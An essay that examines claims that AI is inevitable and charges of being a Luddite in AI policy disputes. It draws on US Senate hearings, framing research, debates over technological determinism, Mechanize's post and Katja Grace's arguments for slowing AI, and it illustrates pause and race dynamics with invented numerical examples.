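# Claims of Inevitability and Charges of Opposing Progress in Disputes over AI Policy

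## Two arguments that recur in disputes over new technology

People who want a new technology slowed, regulated or stopped tend to hear the same two replies. One is that the technology is coming whatever they do. The other is that they are enemies of progress, or "Luddites", after the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Both replies are common in arguments over artificial intelligence (AI).

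In July 2023, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on how to regulate AI. Earlier that year, a number of researchers had called for a pause in training AI systems more capable than those that existed. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, briefly dismissed the idea. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, and he compared the industry to a gold rush with virtually no law (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). The other example is from January 2016, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to the scientists and public figures who had warned that AI could doom humanity, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking (ITIF, 2016).

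The demands that draw these replies continue. Rao (2026) reported in October, in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, that one of the so-called godfathers of AI wanted people to approach AI like other critical technologies, such as medicine or aviation.

### What each reply amounts to

An *inevitability claim* is a statement that a technology will be built or adopted whatever particular people or governments decide. It differs from a forecast that AI will spread quickly because companies are investing heavily in it, which could fail if the companies or a legislature chose differently. Speakers often leave it unclear which they mean. Blumenthal's remark could be a guess that nobody would agree to a pause, or a belief that no agreement would hold. Earlier that afternoon he had called AI "an inexorable flow of development", which suggests the second meaning, but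 in the same speech he asked for licenses for high-risk developers and testing by independent parties.

A *charge of opposing progress* is a reply that dismisses a concern by calling the person who raises it hostile to technology or to progress. When ITIF (2015) announced the nominees for its award, its president, Robert Atkinson, said he wanted to expose how "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology can stifle progress". He was explaining why people object, which has no bearing on whether they are right. Critics of regulation also make other kinds of arguments. ITIF, for example, predicted that frightening the public would reduce investment in AI research, which is a claim about consequences that can be checked.

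Someone who accepts an inevitability claim concludes that opposition is useless, but can still agree with the opponents about the danger. Blumenthal praised the witnesses' "objective, fact-based views" of the risks, including human extinction, at the same hearing where he dismissed the pause. The charge of opposing progress leads people to conclude that opposition is disreputable, though they may well believe it could succeed. Atkinson's complaint makes sense only if it could, since he feared that talk of doomsday "spooks policymakers".

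Anyone who makes both replies at once therefore needs to explain how they are consistent. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, found a version of the same contradiction in industry testimony: witnesses described AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that anything but the lightest regulation might stall it. The usual answer is a *race argument*, which holds that restraint is useless or harmful because a rival will build the technology anyway. On that view, opponents can't stop AI from arriving somewhere, but they can delay it in their own country. The two replies are then consistent, though the race argument needs evidence of its own.

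Supporters of regulation make inevitability claims too. In September 2023, two months after he dismissed the pause, Blumenthal told another hearing that "there will be regulation. The only question is how soon and what?" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). A company lobbyist who believed this would have had as much reason to stop opposing regulation as a researcher who believed his earlier dismissal would have had to stop seeking a pause.

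### Framing

Both replies change what people are arguing about. This is usually called *framing*, which means presenting an issue so that some considerations look relevant and others do not. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) tried to give one definition to a term that several disciplines were using loosely. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, which a speaker can do to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment, or recommend a remedy.

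The standard demonstration, which Entman recounts, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 and to choose between two programs. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent took the certain option. In the next experiment, they described the same programs in terms of deaths: either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent took the certain option. Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so the wording alone caused the difference of 50 percentage points.

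A speaker's omissions can matter as much as what the speaker says. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when news reports offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, either war soon or sanctions first with war probably later. Political leaders had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news. Few members of the public took up the idea as a result, and the leaders felt no pressure to discuss it.

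The claim that AI is inevitable can rule out a ban or a pause, leaving people to discuss how to adapt or how to get there before a rival. The charge of opposing progress is a moral judgment that shifts the conversation from the danger to the character of whoever mentioned it. Neither argument is unique to AI. In *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, Nisbet and Scheufele list "social progress" among the frames that come up in science disputes, along with one they label Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster or runaway science. The second frame includes both calls for precaution and fatalism, the attitude that the path is chosen and there is no turning back. People can therefore agree that a technology is out of control and draw opposite conclusions. An article from the Climate Shift Project describes scholars finding similar images in news coverage of nuclear energy and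 biotechnology, including an unstoppable train that had already left the station.

Finding a frame in a speech does not show that it persuaded anyone. Entman says so explicitly, since audiences bring their own beliefs. In his example, a poll question about mandatory AIDS testing mentions only public health, but a respondent with strong views on civil liberties may still answer no. The disease experiment used an invented case, and nobody pointed out to participants that the options were the same.

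### Three ways a concern can fail

A concern about a technology may have no effect because nobody raises it, because the people in charge ignore it, or because they consider it and reject it on the merits. Only the first two cases are evidence that framing silenced anyone, since in the third the concern got a hearing.

Concerns that nobody raises are the hardest to study. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) used "nondecision-making" for the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths and procedures. *Bias In Agenda-Setting* quotes a fuller definition of theirs, in which demands for change can be "suffocated before they are even voiced". This can happen when people expect a demand to be rejected. Bachrach and Baratz mention a president who sends Congress only the bills he thinks it will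 like, and who then seems powerful because they all pass. Similarly, an aide who expects her colleagues to call a proposal hopeless, or Luddite, may never write it down.

Her silence looks exactly like that of someone who had no such proposal in mind. Debnam (1975) objected in *Nondecisions and Power* that the concept fails to distinguish covert control by particular people from a general bias in the system, and that it gives researchers little they can use. The objection is fair, and it applies with some force to claims about AI. To show that framing kept a concern from coming up, an investigator needs evidence from outside the debate, from people who held the concern, had an opportunity to voice it, and can explain why they did not.

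Concerns leave a record even when they are ignored. Leach notes that two of the three witnesses who testified before Blumenthal in July 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the public letter asking for a pause. Blumenthal was commenting on whether a pause would happen, not on whether it would make anyone safer.

By contrast, Blumenthal also raised AutoGPT in the same hearing, a tool that set ordinary chatbots to taking actions on the internet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answered that such systems were not yet very effective and that he saw no great danger in them so far, although the direction worried him. Even if he was wrong, he rejected the concern on its merits.

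The line between ignoring and rejecting is not always this clear. Feasibility is a proper ground for turning down a remedy, so a legislator who dropped a pause because of good evidence that it could not work would have rejected it on the merits. Without that evidence, saying "it's coming anyway" skips the question. Even with it, the legislator has ruled out only one remedy, and someone still has to propose another way to deal with the danger.

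A subject may also go unmentioned for innocent reasons. Leach concluded that the Senate hearings left the environmental damage and discriminatory outputs of existing AI systems largely unexamined, and she attributed this to shared stories about AI's benefits, its inevitability and its place in American values. But she also found that the witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and people in that industry have little reason to raise those subjects whatever stories they believe. The transcripts alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

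### The concerns, and the people who argue about them

At the July 2023 hearing, Amodei grouped the dangers of AI by time. He put bias, privacy and misinformation in the short term, misuse of systems that are getting better at science and engineering in the medium term, and threats to humanity from fully autonomous models in the long term. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, grouped them by who or what is harmed, listing workers, children, consumers and national security. The two lists, together with the local harms of data centers, give six kinds of AI safety concern, if "safety" is understood broadly.

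*Present harms* come from systems already in use. They include discrimination in what the systems produce, and fraud such as automated scams, to which Leach notes older Americans are especially vulnerable. At an earlier hearing, Blumenthal had illustrated impersonation by playing a fake of his own voice reading words that ChatGPT had written. He called *lost jobs* potentially one of the worst nightmares. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Amodei's main example was biological weapons. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he testified that AI tools could already fill in some of the hard steps of making one, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", and that within two or three years they might fill in the rest.

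On *harm to children*, the senators reasoned mostly from social media, where they said Congress had waited too long. The *local costs of data centers*, the buildings full of computers that run AI, fall on the people who live near them and share their water and electricity. Leach quotes an estimate that data-center capacity under construction in North America rose from 2,688 megawatts at the end of 2022 to 5,341 a year later. *Loss of control* is the concern that advanced AI systems will act against human intentions and that people will be unable to stop them. Bengio told the senators that this worried him most, but he mentioned it in the same sentence as discrimination and disinformation, and he plainly did not think that paying attention to one meant neglecting the others.

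Others regard them as rivals, which explains much of how the parties line up. People who warn of catastrophe, such as Bengio and Russell, give most weight to loss of control and the worst kinds of misuse. Their opponents call them "doomers", a mostly hostile label. Critics of present harms, such as the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation; the best-known statement of this view is a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

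Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared these three camps by reading one text from each: Andreessen's manifesto, a statement of DAIR's research philosophy, and a paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity. They found that Andreessen often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". They also concluded that all three camps present AI's path as predetermined, but their own reading of DAIR and MIRI gives reason to doubt this. They report that DAIR treats AI as something people can reshape or refuse. MIRI wants an international effort to halt or strictly regulate development, which would make little sense if development could not be halted. MIRI is close to certain that disaster would follow if someone built such a system, but a person can believe that and still think it possible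 that no one will build one.

AI companies have the most at stake commercially, but they do not all want the same rules. Amodei asked the Senate to require safety tests before any new model reached the public, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. Legislators hear from everyone and also make their own arguments, as Blumenthal did on both sides of the question. Unions represent workers whose jobs AI may change or eliminate, and they had a smaller part in these hearings. The record of the first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), includes a letter from a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes at Google's parent company.

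## What it means to call a technology inevitable

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that somebody will eventually invent it, that most people will end up using it, that its effects on society follow from its nature, or that nobody can change when it arrives, what form it takes or who gets it. Only the last of these claims makes regulation pointless. A legislator who is sure that a technology will be invented and widely used still has a great deal to decide about its timing, form and distribution.

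The invention of interchangeable parts looks hard to prevent, because two countries arrived at the idea separately, but when and where the system spread depended on governments and buyers. Under this system, manufacturers make each component so uniformly that any copy fits any machine. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, pointed out that France introduced it first and that it then appeared independently in England. It took root in neither country, because governments showed little interest and the market offered little stimulus. It succeeded in the United States, mainly, he thought, because the government supported it, labor was expensive, and no guild traditions stood in the way.

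Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in February 1876, so Americans would probably have had telephones without Bell, though not necessarily the Bell company. In Britain, the Post Office took over nearly the whole network in 1912, while private firms went on running the American one.

Politicians often accept one of the four claims and deny another. In an October 2025 video, Senator Bernie Sanders said that everybody agrees AI and robotics will transform the country, then called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy. The magazine essay *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) treats him as an example of how entrenched determinism has become, since he describes AI as a force acting on Americans from outside. That is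 a fair description of his view of adoption, but Sanders thinks the public can decide who gains from AI, and he spends most of the video discussing how.

### Why someone will probably invent it

The best evidence for the claim about invention is how often people have invented the same thing without knowing of one another. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases, 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three. He argued that this is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries look like the work of one person only because rivals gave up once they heard that someone else had succeeded.

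Heilbroner took simultaneous invention as a sign that inventors work along a well-defined frontier. He attributed this frontier to the limits of available knowledge and workmanship. A steam engine, for example, requires some knowledge of how steam behaves and the ability to cast large iron cylinders accurately. Hero of Alexandria had a small steam machine in antiquity, but James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder in the eighteenth century. Once the necessary knowledge and workmanship exist, many people can take a step that almost nobody could take before. Heilbroner therefore believed that societies that develop technology at all pass through roughly the same stages in the same order. He admitted that his evidence fell well short of proof and that "simultaneity" was an impressionistic notion.

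Lists of duplicate inventions are also biased because they leave out technologies that nobody invented, which could be evidence against inevitability. The duplicate inventors tended to live in societies that rewarded invention and to be working on the same commercial problem. Bell and Gray, for example, were both trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire. Their filings are good evidence that the telephone did not depend on Bell, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had paid for telegraph research.

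The philosopher Nick Bostrom states the claim about invention more carefully than most in his technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. His claim is about capabilities, which people might reach in several ways, and he does not predict when they will arrive. He allows that funding decisions can bring some capabilities forward and delay others, but he thinks even neglected ones will arrive because general progress will eventually make them so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

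Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false. People might never develop some possible capability, even if all other research continued. A permanent worldwide ban on one technology would be an example, and the conjecture in effect assumes that no such ban would last. That assumption is reasonable over thousands of years, but the conjecture is nearly irrelevant over the few decades that concern a legislature, because it has no date and is therefore compatible with any delay. Bostrom drew no fatalistic conclusion from it, and argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people should try to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that offer protection.

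### What determinists have claimed

The claims about adoption and effects belong to an older dispute over technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner thought this was partly right, because a steam-powered factory needs workers who keep to a strict schedule and a hierarchy of supervisors. But the Soviet Union ran similar machinery under a different political system, so he thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager". Heilbroner also relayed a warning about engineers who credited the typewriter with bringing women into office work, when Japan had women office workers but hardly used typewriters.

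The term "soft determinism" comes from the philosopher William James. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin, 2016) quotes a common distinction between hard determinists, who make technology the sufficient or necessary condition for social change, and soft determinists, who consider it a key factor that may facilitate change. The soft version is so mild that few people would deny it, and defending it does not show that any particular effect of AI is unavoidable.

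*Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), a collection Smith edited with the historian Leo Marx, reprinted Heilbroner's essay and returned to the question of how far a society's technology determines its politics, economy and culture. In one essay, the political scientist Bruce Bimber found that writers used "technological determinism" for three ideas. Some meant that a society had come to prize efficiency so highly that it let technical standards settle political questions. Others meant that inventions have consequences nobody intended or can control. Bimber rejected the first use because a society's values can change, and the second because laws and wars also have unintended consequences. He reserved the term for the third idea, that the laws of nature and the technology of the past leave society only one possible future, whatever people want. He concluded that even Karl Marx was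 not a technological determinist by that standard.

Very few people who call AI inevitable hold a view that strict. Blumenthal's comparison of the AI industry to a gold rush, for instance, was about what people want. A gold rush is hard to stop, but governments have issued claims, collected taxes and policed the camps. Heilbroner similarly thought technology had come to look like an outside force because of the market societies that grew up after 1700, in which impersonal buying and selling decided which machines spread and belief in laissez-faire held back political control. He expected technological determinism to remain an issue until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967.

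The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) has offered what may be the strongest modern defense of determinism, and it too depends on conditions. He argues that military and economic competition pushes communities to adopt the same technologies. A community can refuse a technology that would make it richer or stronger, but its rivals may then conquer it, outcompete it, or leave it little choice but to copy them. A historian who studies one community over a few years will see people arguing and choosing, while one who studies many competing societies over centuries will find that most of the survivors made the same choice. Dafoe concluded that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale at which they look.

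Dafoe's argument supports a claim about adoption, and only for technologies that give an advantage in competition, so it covers far less of what people say about AI than it may appear to. It applies well to militaries that face a capable rival, but not to chatbots in primary schools, which are unlikely to affect whether one country can conquer another. Even for weapons, the pressure to adopt them falls if rivals can agree on limits and check that the other side is keeping them, and the race argument depends largely on whether they can.

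People who dislike a technology make deterministic claims as readily as people who are selling it. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, danah boyd (2024) reduces determinism to the form "if x, then y", and points out that the prediction that social media will destroy democracy fits this form as well as the prediction that it will connect the world. boyd suggests instead thinking about technology the way a good doctor thinks about chemotherapy, which changes the odds of various outcomes by amounts that depend on the patient. On this view, technology has large effects but rarely makes any one outcome certain.

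Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar complaint about some people who warn about AI. He examines scenarios in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over, and he objects that the societies in these scenarios slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a sensible criticism of the forecasts, since people who lose their jobs or their say in government usually object. Like MIRI, though, people who issue such warnings may still hope to prevent the outcome.

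### Inevitability as an excuse

Other critics ask what people use inevitability claims for. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology, distinguished several kinds of determinism in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008). One describes how technology and society are related, and historians can check it against what happened. People use another to justify decisions, as when an employer says that new machines leave no alternative to layoffs. Most scholars had long rejected the descriptive kind, but Wyatt thought they should keep studying determinism because managers and politicians still used it to justify their actions.

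*Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (2004) found that leaders of high-tech organizations invoked the "inevitability" of technology when explaining their decisions to the public. This let them present certain organizational changes as unavoidable without taking ownership of them. The move is easier to spot in company reorganizations like those in the study, where someone clearly made the decision, than when a decision is spread across an industry.

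Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made a moral objection to claims of inevitability in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", since those who believe it no longer feel responsible for what they build. He disputed the idea that the computer had arrived just in time to cope with the growing workload of American government, business and the military after the Second World War. Without it, he thought, these institutions might have had to reorganize, perhaps into smaller and less centralized ones. The computer allowed them to carry on as they were, and people then described that choice as a necessity.

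Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School made a comparable argument about personal data in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Executives in the data industry tend to present constant monitoring as the inevitable result of digital technology, an attitude she calls "inevitabilism". Zuboff answers that a search engine can work well without selling predictions of its users' behavior. Google used its data mainly to improve search until the dot-com crash, when anxious investors wanted profits and the company turned to targeted advertising. On her account, particular people chose this business model at a particular time, and the technology would have allowed other models.

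Weizenbaum and Zuboff make a good case that people chose the developments they describe, but it is harder to show that a different choice would have lasted. If Google had held back, another company might have built the same advertising business a few years later, and Dafoe's mechanism gives some reason to expect this. A defender of inevitability can therefore accept Zuboff's history and still doubt that the outcome was avoidable. Google would still be responsible for what it did, even if another company would have done the same.

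A speaker's motives are a poor guide to whether a claim is true. In ThePrint's *AI dominance is not inevitable. The argument is both misleading and exaggerated*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits advises readers to notice who is claiming that AI is inevitable and why, since AI companies make money from its adoption. Their financial interest is a good reason to ask them for evidence, but not a reason to think they are wrong. Sanders, who doesn't sell AI, also believes it will transform the country.

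Eisikovits's better argument is about smartphones. Americans treated them as a fact of life for about fifteen years, until data on teenagers' mental health led school districts across the country to ban them from schools. He concludes that "what seemed fixed turned out to be alterable". This is true of where and when children use phones, but nearly everyone still owns one. The example therefore counts against the claim about control but not the claim about adoption.

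### Rival histories behind forecasts of AI

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that much of the disagreement over the future of AI is a disagreement about history. The paper, by two political scientists, examines the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. It calls people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists are certain that the transformation will come. In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asserted that a technological singularity was coming, a point at which progress runs away from human understanding, although he said that the process leading to it could not yet be predicted and did not matter. The inventor Ray Kurzweil admits that individual technologies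 level off, but argues that each gives way to a steeper successor, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang.

Weak transformationalists consider the same outcome likely. Fisher and Severini put Bostrom here because he made it conditional on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. However, they suspect that his evidence reintroduces the certainty. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators. People who attend a conference on AGI are more likely than most to believe that it is coming.

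Skeptics also appeal to laws of history. The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that growth under competition always flattens into an S-shaped curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle section for the whole. Modis once fitted such a curve to internet use and expected use to level off at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini note that it is now about 92 percent in the United States and still rising. They criticize Modis's method as much as Kurzweil's, because both forecasters pick a curve and then predict the future from it.

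In their view, anyone who forecasts AI's long-term effects has to take a position on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or slow down. They say science can't prove an answer to any of these questions. That seems too strong for the question about innovation. They cite economists who measured the productivity of research and found it halving about every 13 years, which is some evidence, even though a trend can break. A five-year forecast can also be checked against what happens. Their conclusion is safer for forecasts that run to the middle of the century and beyond.

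Whether people can control AI's development is separate from these questions. Someone might believe that machines can be intelligent and that progress will accelerate, and still think governments could license, delay or redirect the work. A skeptic can be badly wrong about what AI will be able to do and still be right that its course is not fixed.

Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Merton called this kind of belief a self-fulfilling prophecy. The standard example is a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. The comparison is only partly apt, because a bank run needs customers who think failure is likely, while a company or government may race to build a technology it considers merely possible if the prize is large enough.

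In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that a nuclear chain reaction was close and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The letter helped start the American effort that became the Manhattan Project. As Technology and Society's essay notes, the Germans never mounted a sustained effort of their own. Einstein's letter had described an atomic bomb as conceivable, and that was enough to prompt the Americans to act, so it is hard to know how much a belief in inevitability would add.

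## The argument that resisting AI is pointless, premise by premise

People who say that AI's course is fixed usually want their listeners to stop resisting it, but they rarely write out the steps in between. In full, the argument is:

1. Someone will build advanced AI.
2. Nothing we do will materially change when or how that happens.
3. What people cannot change is not worth opposing.
4. So we should build it ourselves, or regulate only its uses.

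The advice to regulate uses is consistent with the premises, since a legislature might be unable to stop an invention and still control how people use it. The advice to build is harder to justify, because building AI is one of the things we might do, and by premise 2 it would make no difference, except perhaps to how much money we make. Anyone who recommends building must think it matters who builds AI first, which is a separate claim.

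Premise 1 is probably true, unless governments agree on a worldwide ban and keep to it, so most of the dispute is about premise 2. Its plausibility depends on who "we" are. If one engineer resigns from an AI company, the company will probably hire another. If the company stops, the effect is larger, and if the US and China both stopped, it would be enormous. Someone can therefore accept that she has no influence over AI and still think that others do. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people who discuss what "we" can do generally mean the United States or the AI safety community, as though nobody else could act.

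### Mechanize's defense of the argument

The boldest recent defense is "The future of AI is already written", a 2025 post by Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy. Mechanize wrote that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilization, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes the post at length to rebut it.

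Besides simultaneous invention, Mechanize's main historical evidence was the meeting of the Spanish and the Aztecs in 1519. After some 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, gridded cities, currency, the number zero, hereditary nobles and tax officials. Mechanize inferred that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. It also claimed inventions come quickly once they are possible. By its estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

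Mechanize then addressed the objection that governments have held back nuclear power. It answered that they could do so because coal, oil, gas and dams could replace it at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built and kept them despite efforts to limit their spread. Mechanize thinks AI is more like the weapons, because a machine can in principle do any task and a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind. For similar reasons, it expects AI that replaces workers to win out over AI that helps them.

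This is better than most versions of the argument, because Mechanize specifies which technologies are hard to stop and why. But in the same passage it concedes that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Premise 2 is about when and how AI arrives, so a defender who accepts this has abandoned most of the premise. The remaining claim is that nobody can prevent AI forever, which few people who want AI slowed or regulated need to deny.

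Mechanize's ambitions also make sense only if people can affect when automation arrives. Its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu wants a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’*. Drago goes further and suggests that Mechanize calls automation inevitable because it is recruiting. That is possible, but a person can sincerely believe that an outcome is certain and still want to reach it sooner or profit from it.

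Drago's historical evidence is stronger. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built paved roads, one over sixty miles long. A defender of Mechanize could answer that Mexico eventually adopted wheeled transport. Drago replies that a claim that allows any amount of delay is unfalsifiable, and like Bostrom's conjecture it would be little help to a legislature. Grace gives an example from modern medicine. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. The demand was enormous and the prerequisites were in place, so the incentives cannot have been as irresistible as Mechanize supposes.

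Two other responses to Mechanize disagree about how much people can steer events. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit accepts that humanity is currently bad at acting together, but objects that determinists ignore the possibility that it will improve. *Human agency at stake* warns that another critic of Mechanize, who stressed how much can depend on a few people's decisions, risks the opposite mistake of attributing the course of history to the will and wisdom of individuals. Neither point settles much about AI in the next ten years, since humanity may not get better at coordinating in time.

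### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace's essay came out almost three years before Mechanize's and is still the best answer to it. She was writing mainly for people who feared that AI might cause human extinction but had dismissed the idea of slowing it. She noticed that they applied a double standard, since they were willing to try to design a morally perfect superintelligence, which is extraordinarily ambitious, but thought it unrealistic to ask others not to build a dangerous one.

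She used "slowing down" to mean less AI research in general, a shift from riskier to safer projects, or a halt to certain kinds of work until researchers are confident that the work is safe. The steps she had in mind were mostly ordinary. Researchers can turn down jobs, funders can move their money, companies can agree in advance on the conditions under which they will pause, and governments can limit the supply of chips. She thought people tended to stop thinking about slowing down because they pictured either terrorism or a world government.

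People also coordinate without treaties. Almost nobody eats sand, because hardly anyone would benefit from it, and Grace argues that a machine likely to kill its makers would be just as unattractive to anyone who understood it. The comparison is weaker than she makes it sound, because AI may have a very large upside. Many developers also think the risk is small, and some think it is real but that they will be the ones to avoid it.

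Her more useful suggestion was that people who discuss AI may habitually treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited, and so count a delay that can't last forever as no delay and a law that misses one dangerous project as worthless.

### An illustration: two developers, one of whom stops

Suppose two developers are trying to build the same system, and each succeeds at a constant random rate, 0.5 per year for one and 0.25 for the other (both numbers are invented). If they work independently, their rates add. The average wait until one succeeds is 1 divided by the total rate, and the chance that at least one succeeds within *t* years is 1 − e^(−total rate × *t*).

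| Situation | Total rate | Average wait | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both developers work | 0.75 | 1.33 years | 78% | 99.9% |
| The faster one stops | 0.25 | 4 years | 39% | 92% |
| The faster one stops; the rival takes its staff and chips and doubles its rate | 0.5 | 2 years | 63% | 99.3% |
| The faster one stops; the rival has less to copy and its rate halves | 0.125 | 8 years | 22% | 71% |

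In the first two rows, stopping triples the average wait, although the system almost certainly arrives within ten years either way. Someone who looked only at the ten-year column would miss the delay and conclude that stopping was pointless. Premise 1 is true in this example and premise 2 is false, but a speaker who says "it's coming anyway" can easily pass from the first to the second.

The third row is the best case for skeptics of a one-sided pause. If the rival hires the idle engineers and buys the idle chips, the delay shrinks from 2.67 years to eight months, and it would disappear if the rival tripled its rate. Supporters of a pause therefore have to explain where the people and hardware will go. Drago thinks talented researchers are so scarce that their choices matter a lot, and he mentions one who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. Their choices may matter less as AI takes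 over more of the research.

The fourth row is less familiar, but evidence on how AI spreads makes it plausible. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reports that on a public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly released models and researchers who change jobs. If followers catch up partly by learning from the leader, they should slow down when the leader stops.

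The illustration assumes a constant rate, so a developer is no closer to success after nine years than on the first day, whereas real projects accumulate knowledge. It also leaves out the possibility that AI may speed up its own development. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). If progress accelerates in this way, a pause could gain years if it begins before the acceleration, but might gain very little time if it begins after a rival has reached that point.

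Grace thinks a delay of a few years is worth having because safety research continues in the meantime, relations between governments change, and the public can change its mind quickly, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020. She also notes that safety research may be more productive when it can study more advanced systems, in which case it would be better to save any delay for later, and that steady early progress may prevent a sudden jump by one developer. She knew of no decisive analysis of these arguments. They are good reasons to debate when to slow down, but they don't show that slowing down is impossible.

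### The race argument

A defender of the four steps can concede all this and say that a delay is useless if only one side accepts it, because the rival will then develop the technology first. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds that this race argument against regulation needs three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that the security a country gains by being first outweighs the new dangers of rushing.

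Abiri's chatbot rankings are evidence against the first assumption. They are from early 2025 and are a narrow measure of national power, but a lead that shrinks that fast is a poor reason to give up safety rules. The rankings give less support to the case for one country pausing alone, because a rival a few months behind might soon take the lead.

Whether a country should race at all depends on how dangerous the prize is, and Grace works this out with three simple games. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. In the second game, any building destroys everything, and both players lose 10. In the third, there is a 50 percent chance that it does. One player's average payoffs are:

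| Game | Both build | Only you build | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arms race | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| Building always ends in disaster | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| Building ends in disaster half the time | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

In the ordinary arms race, you do better by building whether or not the rival builds, even though both players would be better off if neither built. When disaster is certain, you do better by holding back whether or not the rival builds. In the third game, you do better by building if the rival builds and holding back if the rival holds back.

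With these payoffs, the third pattern applies whenever the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent. Grace admits that her numbers are made up, and that extinction is much worse than losing a race. If disaster counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower limit drops to about 8 percent, while the upper one stays at 90 because a rival who builds AI has already created the danger. For most probabilities of disaster, then, the sensible choice depends on what each side expects the other to do. Grace puts the median estimate among AI researchers she surveyed at a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity.

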